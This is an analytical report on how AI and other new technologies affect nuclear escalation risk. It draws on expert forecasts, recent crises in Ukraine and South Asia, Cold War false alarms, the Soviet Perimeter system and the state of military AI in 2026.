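These figures estimate only part of what AI adds to nuclear risk. The policy leaves out four nuclear-armed states and does not cover AI that searches for missile launchers, helps hackers or produces deepfakes. It would also leave low-risk and possibly beneficial uses in place. The participants answered in the summer of 2024, when AI was much less capable.

The median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. Many individuals would, but they disagreed about whether to raise or lower it. Greater entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces raised the forecasts slightly.

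The survey also gives a rough check on whether separate measures compound. The experts' median estimates for the six policies multiply to 0.35 times the baseline risk, but they expected the whole package to leave it at 0.5 times the baseline, which suggests they thought the policies overlapped. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.64, and they expected 0.58 for the package, a slightly larger benefit than independent effects would produce. This small gap may mean nothing, because medians don't multiply exactly.

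Some surveys report the share of respondents who expect an event rather than an estimate of its probability. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), for example, 40 per cent of the strategists surveyed foresaw another world war within ten years.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a numerical model to simulate a race between AI that helps a country hide a nuclear weapons programme and AI that helps others detect it. One calculation assumes an average of one attempt to build a bomb every twenty years. The model covers the spread of nuclear weapons and does not estimate the chance that a country with weapons will launch them.

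### Why outcomes can't settle it

Forecasters learn to judge probabilities by making many predictions and seeing how often they are right, but they get almost no such practice with nuclear war. In 2022 a team of professional forecasters for Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35 per cent. No such war began, but a forecaster who had said 3.5 per cent would also have expected none. That outcome was only 1.03 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one.

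Decades of peace provide a little more evidence. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without a war of the kind they modelled would justify rejecting, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a yearly probability above about 8 per cent. Nearly all serious estimates are lower than that. Forecasts of slower, more common changes also take a long time to check. Tetlock and colleagues' *Long range subjective probability* used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons. These could not be fully scored until 2022.

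Estimates can diverge widely when there are no events to correct them. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 specialists and forecasters attended workshops on hypothetical crises between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea. Each crisis began with 25 deaths in 2029. The participants estimated the chance that it would escalate through further stages, such as a nuclear alert and a first nuclear detonation, up to a nuclear attack on an American state.

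For one of the Chinese scenarios, participants' highest and lowest estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the expected wait for such a war would be about eleven seconds under the highest estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe under the lowest.

Part of the gap arises because these estimates multiply the probabilities of several steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 per cent chance gets an overall probability of 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 per cent gets 1 in 10 billion. For the same reason, a technology that made each of the five steps 50 per cent more likely would make the final outcome about 7.6 times as likely, though no single change would look large.

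Participants also disagreed about how all-out war would come about. On average, each participant's figures implied a 70 to 75 per cent chance that such a war, if it occurred, would follow one particular sequence of steps. Yet for every scenario, the participants between them named at least five different sequences as the most likely.

Williams and colleagues had no outcomes to check the forecasts against, so they asked participants to predict one another's answers. People who do this well sometimes forecast events well too. The results conflicted. Experts who were worst at predicting the group's forecast of catastrophe gave a median risk of 25 per cent, against 2 per cent for those who were best. But experts who were good at predicting the group's answers on nearer events, such as conflicts before 2030, tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe.

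Some inputs are easier to check than the final probability. A government can count its false alarms, but Barrett and colleagues had to use figures three decades old because the American warning command stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. They noted that such figures may not apply after equipment and procedures change. RAND later observed that the United States did not seem to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

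Comparisons of risks may be more reliable than estimates of total risk. In the simplified model, tripling q triples the risk from false warnings whatever f and r are, so an analyst can study an amplifier without knowing how likely war is. The Carnegie workshops produced similar rankings of the steps where prevention would help most, even though participants disagreed hugely about probabilities. Their figures also implied that, if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance it would do so before another 100 people had died. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends more work on preventing early alerts, which have happened often enough for historians to study.

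A government could estimate a change in q by timing its warning officers in exercises with and without new software. It has no comparable way to measure r, because everyone in an exercise knows the missiles aren't real.

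## Case histories: Cold War crises and recent wars

Past crises are a useful check on models and forecasts because the leaders involved faced real weapons, but they are hard to use as evidence. In a talk summarised in Stanford FSI's *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2023), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge explained that researchers have to study the effect of "something that does not yet exist" on "something that almost never happens".

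Nobody has seen what AI would do in a major war between nuclear powers, so Talmadge studies older technologies that were new in their own time. Historians can read, for example, what NATO planned to do with its early nuclear weapons. The rarity of nuclear war is a harder problem. No conflict between nuclear-armed states has ever turned nuclear, so historical cases can show what pushed governments towards escalation but not what would lead one to use nuclear weapons in such a conflict.

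### Technology as an intervening variable

Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, examined the effects of technology once a war has begun. Fighting can escalate vertically, by becoming more intense, or horizontally, by spreading to new places, whether or not a government intends it. Social scientists call a new technology an independent variable if it creates the pressure to escalate, and an intervening variable if it only transmits or strengthens pressure from another source, such as a leader's decision to threaten nuclear war.

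These two ideas predict different histories. If technology were the independent cause, plans for escalation should appear after the weapons do and become bolder as the weapons improve.

In 1954 NATO adopted MC 48, a strategy that relied on massive nuclear retaliation against a Soviet attack in Europe. The technology for carrying out this threat was still rudimentary, according to the website South Asian Voices in its 2019 review of Talmadge's article. By the time NATO could plausibly carry out the threat, its leaders were becoming more cautious.

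According to Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, Talmadge's other two cases concern precise targeting and attacks on command systems. Both can give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and Talmadge accepts that technology may add to the danger in this way. But leaders had chosen to develop these capabilities. The American MX missile, for instance, could threaten Soviet silos because the Air Force had asked for a missile accurate enough to do so. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that put more emphasis on attacking Soviet command centres. Better guidance made such strategies practical but didn't give rise to them.

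Talmadge concluded that technology is "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation". This counts against the idea that a new weapon alone can cause a nuclear war between two otherwise calm governments. But technology could still amplify the risk. A technology that doubled the chance of a war turning nuclear would double the risk of nuclear war, even if every such war still began with a political dispute.

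The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* makes a similar distinction but is more pessimistic. It says that changes in military doctrine and technology make nuclear escalation more likely once a conflict has begun. It singles out non-nuclear weapons, particularly American ones, that threaten or appear to threaten an opponent's nuclear forces.

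By 2023 Talmadge had also reached a preliminary finding that when a new technology contributed to escalation, it was usually because policymakers intended it to, and seldom because of a mistake or accident. This challenges the many analysts who worry mainly about misread signals and entangled satellites. But the finding may be less reassuring than it sounds, because a deliberate choice to escalate could still lead to an accidental war. Schelling argued that a leader can frighten an opponent by deliberately creating a situation that might get out of control.

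Cold War Europe may also be a poor guide to other regions. South Asian Voices first applied Talmadge's thesis to the Kargil conflict of 1999, when Pakistani forces occupied mountain positions on India's side of the dividing line in Kashmir. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. The review argued that the weapons hadn't prompted the operation, because Pakistan's army was following an old plan. But Pakistan carried out the plan only after the tests. It may have needed nuclear weapons to feel safe enough to try, even if having them wasn't enough to cause the operation.

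A better example is India's airstrike at Balakot in Pakistan in February 2019. Prime Minister Narendra Modi later regretted that India did not yet have the French Rafale fighter for the air battle that followed. India had attacked without it because the government was determined to punish Pakistan for a bombing in Kashmir.

According to the review, however, technology was likely to have a more independent effect in South Asia than it had in the Cold War. India and Pakistan are neighbours that deeply distrust each other and often exchange fire. Pakistan is also weaker, so it might see a modest Indian improvement, such as a new air-defence system, as preparation for a first strike.

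### Modems and warning radars

The war in Ukraine has been the first long test of many newer technologies in a conflict involving a major nuclear power. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers entered the network that managed KA-SAT, a communications satellite owned by the American company Viasat, and sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems. The satellite was unharmed, but tens of thousands of modems stopped working across Europe, and the operators of about 5,800 German wind turbines lost their remote connection. Ukraine's armed forces were among the network's customers.

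The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing Russian Network Warfare Through the Lens of the Ukraine Conflict* (2026) calls it an initial technical success but argues that Moscow underestimated how resilient commercial services such as SpaceX's Starlink would be.

The Viasat network had no publicly known nuclear role, and Ukraine, the intended victim, had no nuclear weapons, so the attack is weak evidence that cyber operations between nuclear powers are safe. It is better evidence of how far the effects can spread, since it also disabled equipment in several NATO countries. If one of those countries had routed military warnings over the same network, its officers would have had to work out within minutes whether they were the target.

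Two years later Ukraine attacked equipment that did have a nuclear role. In May 2024 its drones targeted two Russian early-warning radar stations, one at Armavir in southern Russia and the other near Orsk, well over 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Satellite images showed damage at Armavir. Both stations detect distant ballistic missiles. A Ukrainian official said that Russia also used such radars to monitor Ukrainian drones and missiles. American officials doubted this and told Ukraine of their concern about the attacks. These radars point up towards space, and the curve of the Earth hides low-flying drones from them at long range.

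Russia's published nuclear policy at the time allowed nuclear use in response to an attack on critical military sites if the damage would undermine its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A warning radar arguably qualifies. Russia made no nuclear response that outsiders could detect. It was already holding an exercise with short-range nuclear weapons in the same part of the country, but had announced it more than two weeks before the Armavir attack.

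The radar attacks are the closest real equivalent to the loss of a warning satellite in an imagined Taiwan war, and Russia doesn't seem to have mistaken them for the start of a nuclear attack. But the attacker was Ukraine, which couldn't follow up with a nuclear strike, so losing a radar to one of its drones was poor evidence that one was coming. Moscow would have had to believe that the United States had ordered the attack to prepare for its own nuclear strike. Russia also had other radars and some warning satellites. The result might be different if an American missile destroyed the same radar during a war between Russia and NATO.

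### Drones against nuclear bombers

The attack on Russia's bomber bases on 1 June 2025 went further, because it destroyed aircraft that could deliver nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service had hidden 117 small drones in wooden cabins on trucks. Operators steered them through Russia's mobile phone network, and Ukrainian officials said that software could complete an attack if the signal failed. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and damaged about ten of those beyond repair.

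The bombers were a clear example of entanglement because they also had conventional uses. Russia had been using them to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, which gave Ukraine an ordinary military reason to attack them.

Russia responded with conventional weapons. Its negotiators met Ukraine's in Istanbul the next day, as planned. President Vladimir Putin told President Donald Trump on 4 June that Russia would have to respond, and two nights later it fired hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Kyiv and other places. The American envoy Keith Kellogg had warned that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces raised the risk because nobody could know what the other side would do.

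One reason for the restraint is that most of Russia's deployed long-range warheads are on submarines and land-based missiles, which the drones didn't hit. In Schelling's terms, the damage Russia could do in retaliation had hardly changed, so neither Russia nor the United States had much more reason to strike first. An attack that destroyed a similar share of Russia's missile submarines would be far more serious.

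The raid still weakened a safeguard. Russia had relied on distance and on air defences suited to aircraft and missiles to protect its bombers, but neither was much use against drones launched from a few kilometres away. Saboteurs could have attacked parked bombers in the Cold War, but attacking several bases thousands of kilometres apart on the same afternoon and getting away would have been much harder.

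Life.ru's *Беспилотники изменили баланс ядерной угрозы в мире, заявил конструктор ЦКБР* (2026) reports a newspaper column by Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone developer, who drew the broader lesson that land, sea and air drones were eroding nuclear weapons' former immunity from attack. Kuzyakin has an obvious interest in this view, and his column isn't evidence of what Russia's generals think. If they share it, they may disperse their weapons or prepare to launch sooner, which would create a danger that the raid did not.

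Nuclear deterrence also helped to bring the raid about. As Trinkunas and Lin recount, Putin placed Russia's nuclear forces on a "special combat duty regime" early in the invasion, and in the autumn of 2022 the Biden administration seriously feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. These fears slowed American supplies of advanced weapons, so Ukraine put more effort into its own cruise missiles and long-range drones, over which Washington had less control. These weapons could reach Russia's oil refineries and eventually its bombers.

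Satellite imagery may have made Russia's early nuclear threats less dangerous. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* argues that optical and radar satellites can help outsiders check nuclear threats against what is happening on the ground. In 2022 American officials said they saw no sign that Russia had moved its nuclear forces to match Putin's words. However, images may show that warheads are still in storage, but not whether a leader is thinking about taking them out. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog* (Kunertova and Herzog, 2025) similarly concludes from the use of cheap drones, open-source intelligence and hypersonic weapons in Ukraine that new technologies have changed the confusion of war without removing it.

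In late 2026, Umland and Bidochko still judged Russia more likely to escalate by conventional or "hybrid" means than by using nuclear weapons (*Russlands eskaleringsmeny*, 2026). Hybrid attacks include sabotage and other hostile acts short of open war. On 1 September 2026, for instance, the German government concluded that Russian state agencies were behind a drone attack on Leipzig/Halle airport.

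*STRATDELA #48* (STRATDELA Newsletter, 2026) quotes a less comfortable reading of the same pattern from the analyst Anatol Lieven. He argues that Western commentators took Russia's failure to attack NATO as proof that its threats were bluffs, then treated limited hybrid attacks as unprovoked aggression, when he thinks Russia meant them as warnings. If he is right, each episode that ends without disaster makes the next one more dangerous, because the West becomes bolder while Russia looks for a clearer way to warn it.

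### Overconfidence in new weapons

For Talmadge, leaders decide what they want and technology helps them do it. Favaro and Williams (2023), in *False Sense of Supremacy*, suggest that technology can also shape what leaders decide. They argue that emerging technologies made Russia's leaders overconfident before invading Ukraine. When the technologies largely failed to deliver victories, Moscow fell back on nuclear weapons and nuclear threats. They expected that this reliance could deepen after the war, when Russia's conventional forces would be weaker.

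On this account, the danger comes from how leaders judge the costs of attacking and escalating, so a weapon can be dangerous even if it doesn't work. A missile that performs badly could still help to start a war if a president believed the claims made for it. Technology would then influence the political decision that Talmadge treats as the starting point. The two studies don't quite contradict each other, since Talmadge's concerns escalation during a war and much of the other concerns the decision to begin one.

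It is hard to show that new weapons caused the overconfidence. Russia's leaders also seem to have misjudged Ukraine's army and people, and if they expected Ukrainians to surrender, they might have invaded even without hypersonic missiles. Trinkunas and Lin mention the possibility that Putin's subordinates were afraid to report the true state of Russia's forces.

The timing of the nuclear threats raises another doubt. Putin announced the special alert on 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion began. The advance on Kyiv was already in trouble, but it was early for Russia to have given up on its new weapons. The aim of keeping NATO out of the war explains the announcement at least as well, and Russia would have had that aim even if the weapons had worked. Later events fit Favaro and Williams's argument better. In November 2024 Russia broadened its published conditions for nuclear use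 to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear power. But it may have been reacting more to Western missile deliveries than to disappointment with its own weapons.

The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) extends the phrase "false sense of supremacy" to nuclear-armed states in general. It says these states tend to believe that advanced capabilities let them control escalation. It also notes that some would now consider using nuclear weapons in more circumstances, including in response to non-nuclear strategic attacks. The generalization is plausible, but the war in Ukraine is only one case, and the leader involved had unusually few people willing to disagree with him.

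Overconfidence in a weapon may fade after it has been used in a war for some time. Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* examines four weapons that Russia first used in Ukraine: two hypersonic missiles, the Oreshnik ballistic missile, and a guided glide bomb. Tracy found that some performed worse than analysts had predicted and others better, but analysts and officials, mostly in NATO countries, came to discuss all four as ordinary weapons. Views of poison gas changed similarly in the First World War. Before it was used, people imagined there could be no defence against it, but by 1918 many soldiers thought it was not very different from high explosive.

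If this pattern holds generally, the risk is highest before a weapon's first use and shortly after it, when leaders know least about what the weapon can do. The pattern is less reassuring for weapons that threaten nuclear forces, because nobody wants to learn how they perform by using them repeatedly.

The Oreshnik also shows how a government can reduce a danger that its own weapon creates. Russia first fired one in November 2024, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, and American officers could not have learned from any warning sensor that this one didn't. Russia said it had notified the United States about half an hour before the launch, through a channel meant to prevent nuclear misunderstandings. Putin wanted to frighten Ukraine's supporters, and the notification let him do so with less risk of a mistaken response, which fits Talmadge's picture of leaders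 who deliberately manipulate nuclear risk. The notification could reduce that risk only if the channel worked and the Americans believed the message.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Both sides in the next crisis had nuclear weapons, which makes it a more demanding test. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The fighting that followed lasted four days.

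| Date | What happened | Possible nuclear significance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | India attacked nine sites that it linked to militant groups; Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft | No known nuclear role |
| 8–9 May | Each side sent drones over the other's territory; India counted 300 to 400 Pakistani drones at 36 places | Drones can expose the air defences that protect more important targets |
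| 10 May | Indian missiles hit several air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi | The base is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal |
| 10 May | Pakistan fired Fatah missiles at Indian military sites, and its army announced a meeting of the National Command Authority | The authority decides on nuclear use |
| 10 May | The two sides agreed to stop fighting | |

Pakistan's defence minister soon said that no meeting of the National Command Authority had taken place. The announcement of a meeting may have been a confused message or an easy way to warn India and the United States, which was pressing both sides to stop. Either way, Pakistan drew attention to its nuclear weapons within hours of the strike on Nur Khan, but had made no comparable gesture over the drones.

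The BrahMos, which India uses with conventional warheads, was probably the missile that worried Pakistan most. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the armed forces had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear weapon. A BrahMos travels about a kilometre a second, so they had to decide during the last 30 to 45 kilometres of its flight.

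Pakistan's leaders had longer than 45 seconds to decide on nuclear war. The country keeps many of its weapons on mobile launchers, and a single missile couldn't have destroyed them all, so they could wait to see what exploded, and they did. The lack of time would matter much more if they thought India was about to kill everyone able to order a response.

An earlier incident shows how much the political setting affects the way a country interprets such a missile. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos into Pakistan. It crashed without killing anyone, and Pakistan demanded an explanation but did not retaliate. When the same type of missile arrived on the night of 10 May 2025, the two countries were already fighting, so a claim that it was an accident would have been much less believable.

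Global Security Review's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2026) treats doubt about whether a missile is nuclear or conventional as a major danger in South Asia. After the ceasefire, Pakistan had to deny an Indian claim that it had fired a Shaheen, a ballistic missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. In August 2025, Pakistan announced a separate army command for conventional missiles. The new command could make Pakistani launches easier to interpret if India can tell the two forces apart and believes the distinction, but it could also give Pakistan more missiles to fire early in the next crisis.

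Hackers on both sides attempted many attacks, but the known damage was small. The police cyber unit in the Indian state of Maharashtra counted about 1.5 million attempts, of which only 150 succeeded. Global Security Review warns that an attempt to disrupt a nuclear command network could start nuclear escalation, but it cites no such attempt in May 2025, and none is publicly known.

False stories about cyber operations may have mattered more than the operations themselves. Pakistani accounts claimed that hackers had disabled 70 per cent of India's electricity grid, which India denied. Indian television channels reported a naval attack on Karachi that never happened. A doctored video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news organisations repeated it.

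The most dangerous rumour was that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. An Indian air marshal denied hitting the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. Pakistan's government could check the rumour by calling its own guards. A rumour about something only the enemy could see, such as preparations to launch, would have been harder to dismiss.

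Technology did not start the 2025 crisis. India had retaliated for attacks in Kashmir before, and it was as determined to do so in 2019, before it had the Rafale, as it was in 2025. Even with the Rafale, it lost some planes on the first night, and within three days it was relying heavily on long-range missiles. These let India strike deeper into Pakistan than it had in 2019, and without sending pilots across the border. One of the sites they reached was next to Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. The case is a reasonable example of technology acting as an intervening variable and amplifying nuclear risk, although nobody can say by how much the risk rose.

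The drones are harder to assess. Shooting one down kills no pilot, so a government can lose dozens without much pressure to avenge them. It may also send them on missions it would consider too provocative for aircraft with crews. Lin-Greenberg (2023) points out in *Evaluating Escalation* that cyber operations and drones have made escalation harder to define and measure. For example, 8 May was a sharp escalation when measured by border crossings, but possibly a pause when measured by deaths.

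### Safety or luck

None of these episodes ended in nuclear use, but that doesn't rule out a high risk. If the Viasat attack, the radar strikes, the bomber raid and the May 2025 crisis had each carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one in all four would have been about 66 per cent.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates two explanations for a record without nuclear war. Either pressure to escalate was low, or it was high and leaders were good at resisting it. The paper takes the second view of the Cold War, though the absence of nuclear war doesn't by itself show which is right. If pressure was low, a technology that doubles it may do little harm, but if governments survived by skill and some luck, a technology that shortens their time to think could remove what saved them. The paper also allows that AI might help leaders manage crises as much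 as it hinders them.

Evidence from inside governments could help to settle this, but it usually arrives late. Americans learned only in 1992 that Soviet troops in Cuba had had short-range nuclear weapons during the 1962 missile crisis. Talmadge could study MC 48 because NATO had declassified it. Nobody outside Russia's government has comparable records of what its officers thought when the Armavir radar failed, including whether they suspected the United States and how long they took to rule it out. India and Pakistan are no more likely than Russia to publish what their nuclear commanders did on the night of 10 May.

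The choice of cases is another weakness, because historians pick crises that left good records or came to seem important, and they may miss a false alarm that a single officer dismissed. Grauer also observes that the collection that included Talmadge's article mostly examined technologies one at a time, while armed forces will use them together. The May 2025 crisis involved drones, missiles, hackers and false videos together, but it lasted only four days, and both governments wanted a way out by the end.

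## Automation already in nuclear forces

Governments automated parts of nuclear warning long before modern AI, and some of the resulting errors are well documented. Four false alarms between 1979 and 1995 show how equipment misled its operators and how people found each mistake.

### Four false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The display looked realistic because it came from a training tape that someone had run on a computer connected to the live warning system. About ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Duty officers contacted the radar and satellite sites, which had detected nothing, and within about six minutes they decided there was no attack. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that ran the warning system, later opened a separate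 site for testing its software.

Early on 3 June 1980, warning screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors detected no missiles, and officers noticed that the number on the screens kept changing in a way that made no sense for a real attack. NORAD traced the fault to a computer chip costing 46 cents. The network constantly sent test messages to check its communication lines. These messages had the format of an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Engineers changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled a warning, and added checks for corrupted data.

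Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed one false alarm from this period. At about three in the morning he took a call reporting 220 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was about to telephone Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. Accounts often date this to November 1979, but the alarm that month came in mid-morning, so June 1980 seems more likely.

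Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch, then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which had entered service only the year before, and operators watching the satellite's images couldn't see any launches. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. The sensors had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The Soviet Union later cross-checked these satellites' signals against those of a satellite in geostationary orbit, which saw the same area from a different angle.

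On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Russian officers feared that a single warhead exploding at high altitude might blind their radars before a larger attack. They alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the radar showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew. Russia and the United States later agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to share launch data, but it never opened.

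### What the human checks contributed

In both American cases, people caught the error by checking data that didn't come from the faulty equipment. That required separate sensors and a working telephone as well as an alert officer. Petrov's judgement mattered more because he had less evidence. The radars couldn't confirm or rule out an attack until any missiles had climbed above the horizon.

People also contributed to these false alarms. Someone ran a training tape on a live warning system. In 1995, the radar correctly detected a rocket, but someone in Moscow had failed to pass on Norway's letter announcing the launch.

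The officers who dismissed these alarms may look better in hindsight than they deserve. All four alarms were false, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have been right each time. The cases show that people can reject a false warning, but not whether the same people would have recognised a real one. Petrov reasoned sensibly that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, yet in 1995 Russian officers took a single missile seriously because a clever attack might begin with one.

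Other officers stood between Petrov and the Soviet leader, and they could have waited a few minutes to see whether radars confirmed the warning. A simple program that raised an alarm only when satellites and radars agreed would also have rejected the 1983 warning. It might have done worse in 1979, when the tape supplied an entire simulated attack. Some specialists doubt that the 1995 episode was as dangerous as Yeltsin made it sound.

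None of the four alarms came during a crisis like that of 1962. Judging by the false-alarm arithmetic, a leader who already expected an attack would have found each alarm more convincing.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also automated part of its retaliation. It feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill everyone able to order a response, so in the 1970s and 1980s it built the Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand".

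The best-documented part of Russia's Perimeter system is a set of command rockets. Each carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcasts launch orders to the surviving missiles as it flies over them. In a November 1984 test, a command rocket sent an order to a long-range missile at another site, and the missile launched. Perimeter entered service in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper that it was still on duty.

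How Perimeter decides when to act is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from the recollections of former officers. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear communications, described a small crew in a deep bunker who could launch the command rockets if three conditions held:

- the leadership had activated the system in advance, during a crisis
- sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory
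- the crew had lost contact with the General Staff

On this account, Perimeter was only partly automatic. Soviet planners considered a version with no crew, but Yarynich and others said the planners rejected it. No public evidence supports claims that today's Perimeter can launch without people or uses modern AI, and nobody outside Russia can check whether it still has a crew.

Yarynich thought the system made war less likely because leaders who trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The argument is good as long as the three conditions are independent. In a conventional war with NATO, Russia's leaders might already have activated the system, and an attack on military communications could cut the crew off from the General Staff. Two of the three safeguards would then be gone, and a launch would depend on the sensors and the crew.

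Secrecy also limited Perimeter's value as a deterrent, since Americans who didn't know about it couldn't take it into account. Russian politicians have since invoked it publicly, as when former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" in a July 2025 post aimed at Donald Trump. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

From the 1960s until 1991, the United States kept rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but surviving commanders, some of them airborne, had to use them. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with former American officials, argues that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but that Russia does.

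### Who has reason to automate

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact. Detecting an attack, briefing the president and sending an order could be sped up only so far, they wrote, so at some point the president would have too little time to respond. They considered other remedies, such as making American forces better able to ride out an attack or placing weapons closer to Russia and China so that those countries faced the same problem. They concluded that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry them out.

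Perimeter reportedly waits for nuclear explosions, but a system meant to solve a shortage of warning time would presumably have to act on the warning itself. It would therefore be exposed to every weakness of the sensors, with no person to check the warning with the radar site. Since American submarines could still retaliate later, a cheaper way to address Lowther and McGiffin's concern is to protect more of the people and radios that would send the submarines the order.

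The proposal had little support among officials. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said weeks later that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated about military AI.

Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green made a more general argument in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). They reasoned that the states least sure of their second-strike forces have the most reason to automate. Suppose automation would raise a large power's chance of retaliating after a surprise attack from 95 to 99 per cent, and a small power's from 40 to 90 per cent. The small power gains 50 percentage points and the large one only 4. If both valued retaliation equally, the small power could tolerate about twelve times the risk of a mistaken launch. (These figures are invented.)

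A small power is also likely to have fewer sensors, less money for testing and fewer people free to question the system, so the states most tempted to automate may be least able to do it safely.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green also worried that a government could lose contact with or control of uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, is the obvious example of such a vehicle. Putin announced a test of its reactor in October 2025.

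North Korea fits their argument best, at least on paper. A law it adopted in 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. That may mean that officers have standing orders, with no machine involved. Like an automated system, such orders would serve to convince an enemy that killing the leader won't prevent retaliation.

Authoritarian regimes may be reluctant to trust software with a launch because, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out, their leaders are especially unwilling to share consequential decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. A dictator has to weigh the fear of a decapitating strike, which favors automation, against the fear of losing control, and may decide differently in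 a crisis.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Experts give very different accounts of how far AI has entered nuclear forces. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025), saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system, but considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as integral to nuclear operations for decades. Much of the difference depends on whether the rule-based software that merges American warning data counts as AI. There is less public evidence about programs that learn from data, and most of it concerns peripheral tasks.

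By 2026 American officials said they were already using AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that the command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions and needed more data scientists. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that a year later his successor called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission. The new commander said they were used to interpret large streams of data. Strategic Command also has non-nuclear duties, so the statement doesn't establish that AI helps to plan or order nuclear strikes.

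Automation in nuclear forces is most visible to outsiders in warning systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two American projects. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a tool that would combine data from satellites, radars and intelligence and look for connections that analysts might miss.

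The first could prevent some alarms like the one in 1983, while the second could weaken the protection that separate sources give.

The specialists gathered by the Federation of American Scientists saw little danger in software that predicts when parts will fail. They were more concerned about planning, targeting and decision support, where mistakes matter more and good data is scarcer. The age of the command system has also slowed adoption, and Hays (2026) adds in *On the Precipice* that too many organisations share responsibility for modernising it.

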